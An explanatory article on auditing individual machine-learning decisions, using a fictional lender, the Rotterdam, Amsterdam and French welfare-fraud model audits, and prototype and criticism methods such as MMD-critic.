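# Explaining and auditing individual machine-learning decisions with archetypes, similar cases, counterfactuals and range checks

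## One decision, and what an auditor can compare it with

Banks, welfare offices and hospitals use machine-learning models to make, or help staff make, decisions about individual people, such as whether to grant a loan, whom to investigate for fraud, or whether a scan shows disease. A model that sorts cases into classes in this way is called a classifier. Training software derives the classifier's rule from past cases. The rule can contain thousands of branches or millions of numbers, so even the developers cannot tell from reading it why a particular applicant got a particular answer.

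An auditor can test a single decision by comparing it with other cases. Here, an "auditor" is anyone outside the team that built a model who checks its decisions, such as a regulator, a court's expert, a journalist or an internal reviewer. The "provider" is the organisation that runs the model and supplies its decisions and explanations. Comparing examples comes naturally to people, and *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) cites user studies in which similar cases convinced people more than other kinds of explanation did. This can also mislead an auditor, because a convincing example can accompany a bad decision.

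### A small lender

A fictional lender's model uses two input values, called features. They are yearly income, in thousands of euros, and the number of missed payments. The score is income minus 10 for each missed payment, and the lender approves anyone who scores 30 or more. The lender fitted this formula to seven earlier applicants, called training cases. Ana is a new applicant.

| Case | Income (thousands of euros) | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
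|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 15 | 0 | 15 | refused |
| H | 15 | 4 | −25 | refused |
| C | 31 | 1 | 21 | refused |
| A | 36 | 1 | 26 | refused |
| B | 38 | 0 | 38 | approved |
| D | 45 | 1 | 35 | approved |
| G | 90 | 0 | 90 | approved |
| Ana | 34 | 1 | 24 | refused |

A real credit model may have hundreds of features and a far more complicated formula, but it also computes a score from the feature values and compares that score with a threshold (here 30) to make a decision. The lender can change the threshold without changing the formula. If it lowered the threshold to 20, Ana, A and C would all get loans.

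We can plot the applicants on a graph, with income on the horizontal axis and missed payments on the vertical axis. The points that score exactly 30 form a slanting line. It starts at an income of 30 for people with no missed payments and passes through 40 at one missed payment and 50 at two. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the decision changes. Everyone on the line or to its right gets a loan. Ana is to its left, at the same height as C and A, and D is at that height on the other side. In a more complex model, the boundary bends and may enclose isolated regions, and with hundreds of features nobody can draw it.

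### Explaining one refusal and grading the whole model

Researchers call an explanation of one decision local and a description of the model's general behaviour global. The most important factor can differ between the two. Górski (2026) observes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that a model may give half of its total weight to income while credit history decides a particular application.

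Accuracy and fairness figures are even further removed from a single decision, because they are averages over many decisions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, study one common fairness measure, the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. No auditor can estimate that gap from one query, and their simulated auditors used between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. An auditor also cannot judge a single decision from the gap. A lender could approve men and women at identical rates and still have refused Ana because a clerk mistyped her income.

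High accuracy does not settle her case either, since equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained medical-image classifiers in batches of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. With two exceptions, statistical tests found no difference in accuracy between the models in a batch. Yet the share of images on which the models in a batch did not all agree ranged from 1.2% in one set of blood-cell models to 50% in one set of breast-ultrasound models, where the diagnosis for half the images depended on the random starting values.

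The same thing happens in college admissions, with people instead of images. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models for a selective US university from slightly different historical data. The models performed alike overall but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. They then randomly varied which model's score admissions officers saw across 19,545 applications, and found that the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chances. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and their judgment kept the models' disagreement from having much effect on admissions. When a lender applies its threshold automatically, no one reviews the score in this way, so the choice of model can change who gets a loan.

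How often similarly accurate models disagree about a person varies a good deal. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) compares similarly accurate models that predict reoffending, and finds that they can agree on individuals substantially more than worst-case theory suggests. Auditors should therefore measure how much one person's result depends on luck in each system, since the headline accuracy figure does not measure this.

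### Four questions about Ana

An auditor who takes up Ana's refusal can ask:

- Which typical or extreme applicants does Ana resemble?
- Who among the training cases is most like her, and what did the lender decide about that person?
- What change in her income or payment record would have got her approved?
- Did the training data contain anyone like her at all?

All four depend on what "like her" means, and the usual measure of likeness is distance. On the graph paper, the distance between two applicants is the length of the straight line between their points. It equals the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature. The same formula works for any number of features, although only two fit on paper.

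Distance measured with a ruler on the graph counts one step across and one step up equally, so it depends on the units. With income in thousands of euros, one missed payment counts as much as 1,000 euros of income. If income is in euros, the same missed payment counts only as much as one euro, and payment records barely affect the comparison. The lender's own score gives a missed payment the same weight as 10,000 euros of income. E and H, for example, earn the same and are close together on the graph, but their scores differ by 40 points.

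Choosing units or weights therefore means deciding what makes two people alike. Poché and colleagues point out that a distance on the raw features mostly describes the data and reveals little about how the model works. Some methods instead weight each feature by its importance to the model, or measure distance between the internal values that a neural network computes just before its output. Researchers have not agreed on which choice is best. People can also misread a well-chosen match. For example, someone shown two red, round objects may assume that colour made them similar when the model relied on shape.

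Checking whether the data contained anyone like Ana requires a second idea, the convex hull, which is the smallest region without dents that contains all the training cases. A rubber band stretched around the seven training points would tighten into the outline of this region, a triangle with corners at E, H and G. B lies on the bottom edge and the others are inside. The hull also contains every weighted mixture of the training cases. For example, half of E and half of G makes an applicant with an income of 52.5 and no missed payments. Ana lies inside the triangle, but this is limited reassurance because a hull can have large empty areas, and this one contains no training case with two or three missed payments.

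Auditors and statisticians use "archetype" for different things. A constructed archetype is a profile that an auditor composes by setting several features at once, such as a single mother with money problems. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues used such profiles to test Rotterdam's welfare fraud model in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. A statistical archetype is one of a few extreme points that an algorithm computes from the data so that every case is approximately a weighted mixture of them. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman, who published it in 1994 after work on ozone simulations so slow that researchers could model only a few representative days. When the algorithm looks for more than one archetype, the best-fitting ones lie on the edge of the convex hull. For the small lender, three archetypes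 would be E, H and G. Constructed archetypes start from somebody's suspicion about the model, but a statistical archetype may not match anything that anybody thought to suspect.

### What the auditor has to hold

The comparisons an auditor can make depend on access. With query access, the auditor can submit inputs and see outputs. With model access, the auditor has the model file itself, and with data access, the auditor can see the training data. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare query access to crash-testing a car, and having the model's internal numbers to also being able to inspect every component.

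An auditor who has only query access can submit altered copies of Ana's application, with a higher income or a cleaner record, and see whether the decision changes. The auditor can also score a constructed archetype. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) builds on this possibility and argues that an automated decision can be explained without explaining the system's internal logic.

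The number of queries an auditor needs depends heavily on what the provider returns. If it returns only "approved" or "refused", the auditor learns nothing from altered copies until one crosses the boundary, while a score shows the effect of every step. In one test in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), a fairness audit needed 2,349 queries on average with decisions alone and 708 with the model's raw scores. Scores should also reduce the number of queries needed to search around a single applicant.

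An auditor who queries a model also depends on the provider to answer honestly. Goyal and colleagues simulated a provider that sometimes returned the model's response to a different input from the one submitted. A detector given only the decisions did no better than guessing, but it improved when given raw scores, and again when given the values inside the network. Access to those internal values helped little in estimating fairness gaps, where more queries and a larger analysis model helped more. The classifiers in both experiments were small and had only five inputs, so the exact figures may not carry over to a bank's model. The reason internal values helped more with detecting false answers probably does carry over, since a false output looks much like a true one, whereas a fairness gap is a property of the outputs themselves.

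With model access, the auditor can run as many altered copies of the case as computing power allows, trace the decision boundary and measure distance inside the network, without relying on the provider's replies. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, want auditors to have at least this much access. They object to query-only audits mainly because no one can try all possible inputs, so auditors have to guess which to try. Cen and Alur set query access as the minimum and agree that many audits need more. The objection is weaker for one person's decision, because the auditor searches only the neighbourhood of a known case, though with hundreds of features even a neighbourhood is large.

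Queries do not show who was in the training data, and the model file usually doesn't either. An auditor therefore needs data access to find the nearest neighbour (the training case closest to Ana), pick out typical cases, compute statistical archetypes or draw the hull. Data access alone is not enough to audit the decision. Cen and Alur stress that the same training data can produce many different models, so the seven cases without the formula would not show how the lender treats Ana. To find the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the closest training case that received the other decision, an auditor needs both the cases and the model's decisions on them.

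Auditors who are more independent of the provider tend to have less access to the system. According to Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, internal teams typically have full access, regulators have partial or full access, trusted third parties have partial access, and outside researchers and civil society groups can only query the system. The most independent auditors can therefore usually test altered versions of Ana's data, but have to rely on the provider to tell them who resembles her.

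### Why a comparison cannot show that the refusal was correct

None of these comparisons shows by itself that the lender was right to refuse Ana. If the applicants most like her were also refused, the lender was consistent but may have been wrong to refuse them all. The smallest change that would get her approved follows from the 10-point deduction for each missed payment, so it can't show whether that deduction is sensible. A model can also misjudge an applicant who resembles those in its training data.

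Górski distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. The parties to a court case expect a judge to give facts, legal grounds and an argument that connects them, not a description of the brain activity behind the ruling. He thinks the right to an explanation in European law, at issue in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, should include this kind of justification.

Because Ana was refused the loan, an auditor cannot check the decision by seeing whether she repays it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that banks do not observe repayment by people they turn down, so tests on approved applicants misrepresent a model's accuracy and fairness for everyone who applies. Repayment outcomes can be missing for most applications. For the US online lender LendingClub in 2012, *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 issued loans, of which 8,644 ended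 in default, and 337,277 rejected applications with no repayment outcome.

A standard statistical method for handling missing outcomes of this kind uses a shadow variable, which here would be a characteristic that predicts repayment but had no direct effect on who was approved. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, re-examined a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable shadow variable in either. He argues that this was inevitable, because a lender that scores applicants for repayment will already be using the characteristics that predict it.

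## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model, tested with invented profiles

Missing outcomes also limited one of the most detailed outside audits of a government model. From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used machine learning to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Braun and colleagues audited the model for Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which published the findings with WIRED in March 2023. They had the model file, the code and the training data, but no record of who was found to have broken the rules. They could measure how a score changed when a person's characteristics changed, but could not check whether the score was right.

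A high score could lead to a check of bank statements or a home visit, during which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Some people lost part or all of their benefits because of small errors.

### How the journalists obtained the model

Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. It also sent the list of features, its own performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. It released the model file later, when it faced possible court action.

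The city refused to hand over the training data, citing privacy. Instead, it sent a web page with charts of each feature, and the page's source code contained the real rows of data behind the charts. The city confirmed that it had included them by mistake. The rows held no names, phone numbers or postcodes, and the journalists decided to keep them for the analysis and delete them after publication.

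Few auditors can count on such an accident. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers describes US agencies that ignored requests for information about privately built fraud models or called the results of validation tests confidential.

### From 315 features to one score

The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and Rotterdam took over development in 2018. The model used 315 features, including age, gender, neighbourhood and the length of a person's last relationship. About 20 concerned language, and 54 recorded caseworkers' subjective assessments. For some of these assessments, the software turned any written comment into a 1 and an empty field into a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

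The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, each labeled "fraud" or "no fraud". The fraud label included honest mistakes. The software built 500 decision trees from these cases. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, here at most nine, that ends in a number. The software fitted each new tree to correct the earlier trees' errors, a method called gradient boosting. To score a person, it combined the numbers from all 500 trees and scaled the result to between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score, and the top tenth were liable to investigation.

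In Ana's case, a missed payment always subtracts 10 points, but Rotterdam's model has no such fixed effects because the answer to one question determines which questions follow. The WIRED article, republished as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), gives the example of a tree that uses questions about children and relationships for women but about language and money for men. Changing a person's gender would send them down another branch, which might raise one person's score and lower another's. To measure the overall effect of gender, an auditor has to try the change on many people.

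### Giving everyone the same value

Lighthouse Reports made two kinds of comparison for each feature. The simple one took the real data and asked what share of each group scored above the threshold, which the journalists set at the top 10% of scores in the training data. Men and women are treated alike by this measure if

P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man),

where P(flagged | woman) is the probability that the model flags a person, given that she is a woman.

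The other comparison was an attribute swap, in which an auditor changes one chosen feature and holds the rest fixed. For gender it went as follows:

1. Make two copies of the whole dataset.
2. Set every person in one copy to male and every person in the other to female.
3. Run both copies through the model.
4. Compare each person's two scores, and the share of each copy above the threshold.

The condition for equal treatment is then

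P(flagged | woman, C = c) = P(flagged | man, C = c),

where C stands for all the other features. Since the two copies contain the same people with the same ages, addresses and histories, only the gender field can cause a difference between them.

Some features cannot sensibly change alone. If the field for parenthood is "true", the number of children must be at least one. The journalists found more than 130 such dependencies by reading the city's code and examining the data, and they changed linked features together. For example, they tested the nine yes-or-no fields for a person's district as a set.

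For features with many possible values, such as days at the current address, the journalists made copies at selected values (0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 days). They avoided ranges such as 11 to 100 because the model's trees split at exact values, and a split inside a range would have grouped people whom the model scored differently. They also repeated the tests on an artificial dataset with similar statistical patterns, in case the model behaved unusually on the cases it was trained on, and most results were similar.

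Poor Dutch had one of the largest effects. When the journalists gave everyone poor Dutch across the language fields, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when everyone spoke it well. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination by origin to select people as high-risk based on language. Age affected the average score more than gender or parenthood did. The average rose from 0.45 at the oldest age tested to 0.559 at the youngest.

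Gender had a smaller effect, and its size depended on the comparison. In the real data, women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's. When only the gender field changed, the gap was almost 0.02. The first gap was smaller because men and women in the data also differed in other ways, which together offset about half the effect of gender. Lighthouse Reports suggested that women may have had better Dutch, but did not establish the cause. In the artificial data, the offset was large enough that the model flagged men slightly more often, although changing only the gender field from male to female still raised scores.

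Even a gap of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 matters because many people score close to the threshold. In the swap, the model flagged 1.13 times the expected number of people when everyone was female and 0.90 times when everyone was male. Women were therefore 1.25 times as likely as men to be put in the high-risk group.

For parents, the difference was in the opposite direction. They appeared in the high-risk group almost 1.7 times as often as expected from their share of the data, but making everyone a parent of one child raised the number flagged to only 1.09 times the expected level. Most of the excess came from features associated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. The result of the swap is what a parent needs to find out whether having a child counted against her, but a city checking whether it investigates parents disproportionately needs the simple comparison, because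 an investigation is just as unpleasant when another feature causes it.

### Building Sara and Yusef

Because 315 features have too many combinations to test, the journalists invented two archetypes, drawing on the single-feature results and more than a dozen interviews with people who had been investigated. Sara is a single mother of two who has recently left a long relationship and runs out of money before the end of the month. Yusef came from Iraq, speaks Arabic, has not passed his Dutch exam and shares a flat in a neighbourhood with many migrants.

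The journalists extended the swap to several features at once. For Sara, they made a copy of the dataset for every combination of the features in her profile, so gender and parenthood alone required four copies. Being female added 0.018 to the average score of parents and 0.022 to that of non-parents, so neither feature amplified the other's effect. The journalists then varied relationship length and money problems. The average score was highest for women with children, a last or current relationship of two years and 500 days of financial difficulty. The model flagged mothers with financial difficulties almost three times as often as men with the opposite characteristics. Sara's description included being single, but that field had little effect.

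To test Yusef's profile, they copied the dataset, set everyone's district to Delfshaven, where nearly 70% of residents have a migrant background, and gave everyone three roommates. Then they added weak Dutch and a caseworker's doubts about finding work, because the two tended to occur together in the data. After they set all the language-related fields to match, 15.44% of people in the copy scored above the threshold, compared with 10% in the original. A further change to the caseworkers' comment fields raised this to more than 16%.

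Combining the two profiles produced the largest contrast. When everyone in the data became a migrant mother, the model flagged more than 26% of them, over five times as many as when everyone became a single Dutch man. Both ratios compare extremes that the journalists assembled from features already known to raise or lower scores. The migrant mother's figure is about 2.6 times the original 10%, which better describes how far she stands from an ordinary recipient in the data.

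### One man's place in the ranking

Averages over a whole dataset do not show what happens to one person, so the journalists also composed a "mode individual", who had the most common value for each feature, subject to the dependencies. They did not have the scores of all the city's recipients to compare him with. Instead, they generated 30,000 random scores from a bell curve with the mean and spread that the city had supplied.

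In the version that the Pulitzer Center republished, this typical recipient is a 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who starts at rank 16,815. Higher numbers are closer to investigation, and the top tenth begins at about 27,000. Each row below keeps the earlier changes and adds another.

| Profile | Change | Places moved | New place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sara | Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Sara | Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
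| Sara | Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Sara | Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |
| Yusef | Speaks Arabic and not Dutch | 3,396 | 20,211 |
| Yusef | Roommates, in a mostly migrant neighbourhood | 5,245 | 25,456 |
| Yusef | Caseworker doubts he will find work | 3,290 | 28,746 |

Both profiles end in the top tenth. Sara differs from the starting man in eight of the 315 fields, and Yusef in only five.

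Counting places in a ranking can mislead readers about which change mattered most. Scores on a bell curve cluster in the middle, so a small rise there overtakes many people, while the same rise near the top overtakes few. When Sara's places are converted back into scores, her money problems moved her by about 0.48 standard deviations and her gender by about 0.41, even though gender moved her more than twice as many places. The order of the changes also matters, because each effect depends on the features already in place. The table reliably shows where Sara ends up in the simulated ranking, but it is a poor guide to how much each characteristic contributed to her position.

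### Fifty-two people under 27

People under 27 made up about 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients. The training set included 52 of them, while a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. According to the city's own evaluation, age was the most important feature, with nearly three times the influence of the next one.

The model therefore gave young people high scores on very little evidence. If half of 52 randomly chosen people had broken the rules, the margin of error on that share would be about 14 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for 880 people. The margin widens when a tree divides the 52 by gender, children or district. The 52 were probably not a random selection, because Rotterdam also investigated people after anonymous tips and in themed checks on a particular group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

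Trees also apply results from older people to younger ones. A tree gives the same value to everyone who reaches the same end point, so if its lowest split on age is at 30, a 22-year-old gets a value based mostly on people in their late twenties. That value might suit the 22-year-old, but it is almost impossible to check with the training data.

The size of the swap experiment can obscure this weakness. Scoring all 12,707 people as if they were young shows convincingly that the model penalises youth, but it adds no evidence about how young people behave. Checking that an applicant's age falls within the range of the training data would not have helped much either, because the data included a few young people. Chemists use more formal tests for unfamiliar inputs when they predict toxicity.

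### What the swaps could not settle

The city withheld the fraud labels on privacy grounds, so Lighthouse Reports could not tell whether the groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often. The labels would not have fully answered that question, because they depended on whom the city had chosen to investigate. If most women in the data had come from tips and most men from random checks, women could appear more dishonest simply because tips find more violations.

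As with Ana's refusal, showing which inputs change the model's output does not justify the change. For example, people who read Dutch badly may well make more mistakes on complicated forms, and the fraud label included honest mistakes. A prediction of more violations among them could therefore have been accurate, but a city would still have to explain why it investigated people for fraud when their problem was language.

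Some of the people in the copied datasets were also implausible. The dependencies ruled out contradictions, such as a parent with no children, but allowed a person over 60 to have a young child. The model may never have to score such a person in practice, and its score for one is unreliable but still counts towards the average. Repeating the experiment on artificial data does not solve this, because the same swap creates the same unlikely people. An auditor could reduce the problem by also reporting the result for only the rows where the change produces a plausible person.

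The threshold is uncertain too. About half of the people in the training data had a fraud label, compared with roughly 21% in a random sample of recipients, and scores were higher in the training data than in the city as a whole. When the journalists used an estimate of the real threshold, the share of migrant mothers above the threshold rose from 26% to nearly 50%. The city retrained the model every year, so the figures describe only the 2020–2021 version. About 70% of its features were already in the 2017–2018 version.

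Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed which features the model used four times before suspending it in 2021, and had decided that the language features were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It conceded that the model could never be entirely free from bias. The code included a test for over-represented groups, but the city said it had never run this test, only similar ones. It defended the purpose of the checks, arguing that finding unreported changes early spares people larger repayments later. It was working on a replacement model but declined to share details.

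### Amsterdam, where auditors could count the errors

Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults with Smart Check, a welfare model that scored new applications on 15 features, none of which was gender, nationality or age. Auditors therefore could not test it by swapping an applicant's gender. The model could still be biased because its features could vary with gender or nationality, so auditors had to look for bias in the results.

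Unlike Rotterdam, Amsterdam had outcomes that auditors could use. The city ran an early version on recent applications, and staff then re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports designed tests that the city ran on its own data, returning only totals. For the first version of the model they gave these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
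|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The Rotterdam audit could produce only the first row. The other three require data on outcomes, and they do not all show the same group faring worse. Non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, but flagged Dutch applicants were more likely to be innocent than flagged non-Dutch applicants. When groups differ in how often their applications merit investigation, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise all of these measures. Amsterdam chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

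By that measure, the first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds that it wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women, while human caseworkers had tended to err against women and Dutch nationals. For applicants with a non-Western nationality, the city gave less weight to past cases that had merited investigation and more weight to those that had not, then retrained the model. The nationality gap almost disappeared.

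The bias returned in the opposite direction when the city tried the retrained model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports attributes the rise in total flags to a threshold that was probably too low, but found no simple explanation for the reversal. Chance may have contributed, because only a fraction of those applications were wrongly flagged, and splitting them by group leaves even fewer to compare.

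The city's own account is more favourable than that of Lighthouse Reports, which found more investigations and almost no improvement in picking the right cases. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The alderman responsible stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, still includes the earlier finding that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

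Because the journalists worked through the city, they had to trust its totals, which covered only one characteristic at a time. The city also could not exactly reproduce its own split of the data into training and test cases. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for nationality could leave a bias against migrant women in place. Rotterdam's combined profiles could be used to test for that kind of overlap, but not to count errors. An auditor with outcomes for individual people could do both.

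### Profiles in France and in more recent audits

An auditor can build profiles without any training data, though they will be less realistic. In late 2023 Lighthouse and the newspaper Le Monde examined models from the CNAF, the French agency that pays family and housing benefits. They had the source code but no dataset. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine*, they fixed the features that defined each profile and varied all the others to find the lowest and highest possible scores. Averaging over that range gave a score of 0.33 for a family with a stable income and 0.66 for a disabled person in work. The danger zone began at about 0.6.

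That average includes combinations of features that real households rarely have. For instance, having a teenager raised the score and being over 34 lowered it, but most parents of teenagers are over 34. Rotterdam's copied rows avoided much of this problem because all the values outside the profile came from a real person.

The CNAF has since replaced the model. The CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes a version trained on 12,000 randomly selected files, which avoids Rotterdam's problem of learning mainly from people already under suspicion. The agency also published an odds ratio for each feature, which is the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds of a large, lasting overpayment. The odds are the probability that a file contains such an overpayment divided by the probability that it does not. In the version for the period before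 France introduced pre-filled income declarations, having a child over 19 at home multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises an 18% risk to about 25%.

In a model of this type, a table of odds ratios shows the effect of every single-feature swap, and each swap multiplies the odds by the same amount for everyone. Dependencies between features still matter. If the child is a student, a separate feature multiplies the odds by another 1.5, and the risk reaches about 33%.

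The CNAF uses profiles differently in its own bias checks. Its *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données* (2025) records that staff compared each profile's share of the top 5% of scores with its share of all recipients. This is the simple group comparison, applied to real people who fit a description. Members of the agency's ethics committee asked whether the model might discriminate indirectly against single parents. The agency answered that the model's features reflect the rules of each benefit, some of which lead to more mistakes. Its figures showed a much higher risk of overpayment among single-parent families. The dispute continues in court. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the digital-rights group and its allies have submitted an internal 2025 CNAF study that they say acknowledges discriminatory effects.

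Versluis (2025), in *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reused 13 Rotterdam archetypes and the artificial dataset from the Lighthouse project on newly trained models of the same type. Small changes in the input data or its weighting could substantially alter which profiles came out worst. The finding that Sara was disadvantaged therefore applies to one trained model, and an auditor would have to repeat the test each time the city retrained it.

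When a model leaves out a sensitive feature, auditors can't test that feature by changing it in a profile, but the model's scores may still differ between groups. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a Latin American child-welfare model that used 280 features and data on 3.9 million children. The developers deliberately left out indigenous status, yet indigenous children received an average predicted risk of 1.0, against 0.78 for other children. The auditors could find this gap only by comparing the groups. They delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

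## Home-credit applicants compared with typical and extreme cases

The journalists invented Sara and Yusef, but an auditor who has the training data can use software to find comparison cases in it. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes AI Explainability 360, a free toolkit built by IBM researchers. In its lending demonstration, a loan officer sees a few past applicants who resemble the current one, each with a numerical weight.

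The demonstration uses data from a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The data cover 10,459 homeowners who asked for a line of credit of $5,000 to $150,000, secured by their home. Each record has 23 features from a credit report, such as the number of accounts and the share of the credit limit in use. The label is "bad" for the 5,459 people who fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account, and "good" for the other 5,000. Applicants whom the lenders turned down have no label, so the data have the same gap as LendingClub's.

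The AI Explainability 360 tutorial uses a neural network with only 262 adjustable numbers, which predicts the label correctly for 72.2% of test applicants. It also fits a readable formula that adds or subtracts points for conditions such as an average account age of 52 months or less, and this formula is correct for 72.6%. An auditor could therefore ask a lender with similar data why it needs a model that people can't interpret.

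### Robert and three people who defaulted

The demonstration gives the anonymous applicants first names. For Robert, the officer sees three earlier customers. The table shows the weights and 10 of the 23 features.

| | Robert | James | Danielle | Franklin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | – | 0.690 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Outcome | – | defaulted | defaulted | defaulted |
| External risk estimate (higher is safer) | 78 | 71 | 72 | 69 |
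| Average age of accounts (months) | 54 | 43 | 74 | 167 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 33 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| Total accounts | 41 | 41 | 41 | 8 |
| Accounts never in arrears (%) | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Months since last credit inquiry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit inquiries in the last six months | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Revolving debt, such as credit cards (% of limit) | 21 | 17 | 16 | 85 |
| Instalment debt (% of original loans) | 11 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
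| Months since last late payment | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The officer in the demonstration notices that Robert and the other three applicants each had a lender check their credit file within the past month. Because the other three resemble Robert in other ways and all defaulted, the officer decides to turn him down for now.

The table supports that decision poorly. Robert has a better risk estimate than all three defaulters. James, who has by far the largest weight, still owed 89% of his instalment loans, while Robert owed 11%. The recent credit check also does little to distinguish Robert from good customers. In the tutorial, an approved applicant and four of the five approved customers the software selects for comparison also have a 0 for that feature.

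Some of the records look wrong. Franklin has 36 satisfactory accounts but only 8 accounts in total, and a credit check in the past month but none in the past six months. Robert has 0 months since his last late payment, although he has never paid late. The raw data use negative codes when a value does not apply, and the cleaned version appears to turn these codes into zeros. Someone who has never paid late then has the same value as someone who paid late this month. An auditor should check for such errors before trusting any measure of similarity.

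### Finding typical cases

A prototype is a real case that is typical of the data. One way to find prototypes is to look for a small set of cases that are spread out like the whole dataset, with many where the data are crowded and few where they are sparse. A quantity called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures how far a set falls short of this. It requires a similarity function, or kernel, written k. A common choice is

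k(x, y) = exp(−γd²),

where d is the distance between cases x and y, and γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Identical cases have a similarity of 1, and cases far apart have a similarity near 0. For n data points x and m prototypes z,

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where each sum runs over all pairs. In words, this is the average similarity within the data, minus twice the average similarity between data and prototypes, plus the average similarity among the prototypes. The data fix the first average. To make the total small, the prototypes must be close to many cases without being close to one another.

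A large dataset has too many possible sets of prototypes to try them all. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) presents MMD-critic, a method that builds the set one case at a time, each time adding the case that most improves the set's total score.

To apply this to the small lender's seven training cases, suppose that one missed payment counts as much as 10,000 euros of income, as in the lender's own score, and that the similarity between two cases is exp(−d²/400), where d is the distance between them in thousands of euros. The first prototype is A, whose average similarity to the seven cases is 0.55. C's average is almost as high, at 0.53, but its similarity to A is 0.94, so adding it would mostly repeat A. The method adds E instead, and then D.

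Kim and colleagues argue that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex dataset, and that people also need criticisms, which are real cases that the prototypes represent badly. To find them, MMD-critic computes for each case

f(x) = average similarity to the data − average similarity to the prototypes.

A value far from zero means the prototypes misrepresent how many people are like x. The method picks cases with large positive or negative values as criticisms, favouring ones that differ from one another. With A, E and D as prototypes, the two criticisms are G, who earns 90,000 euros, and H, who missed four payments. An auditor who read only the prototypes would not know that the lender's data included such people.

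The choice of distance measure matters here too, as the Alan Turing Institute's *Prototype and Criticism Models* warns. If a missed payment counted as only 1,000 euros, E and H would have a similarity of 0.96. The number of prototypes is also a choice, and with more of them, some criticisms would become prototypes.

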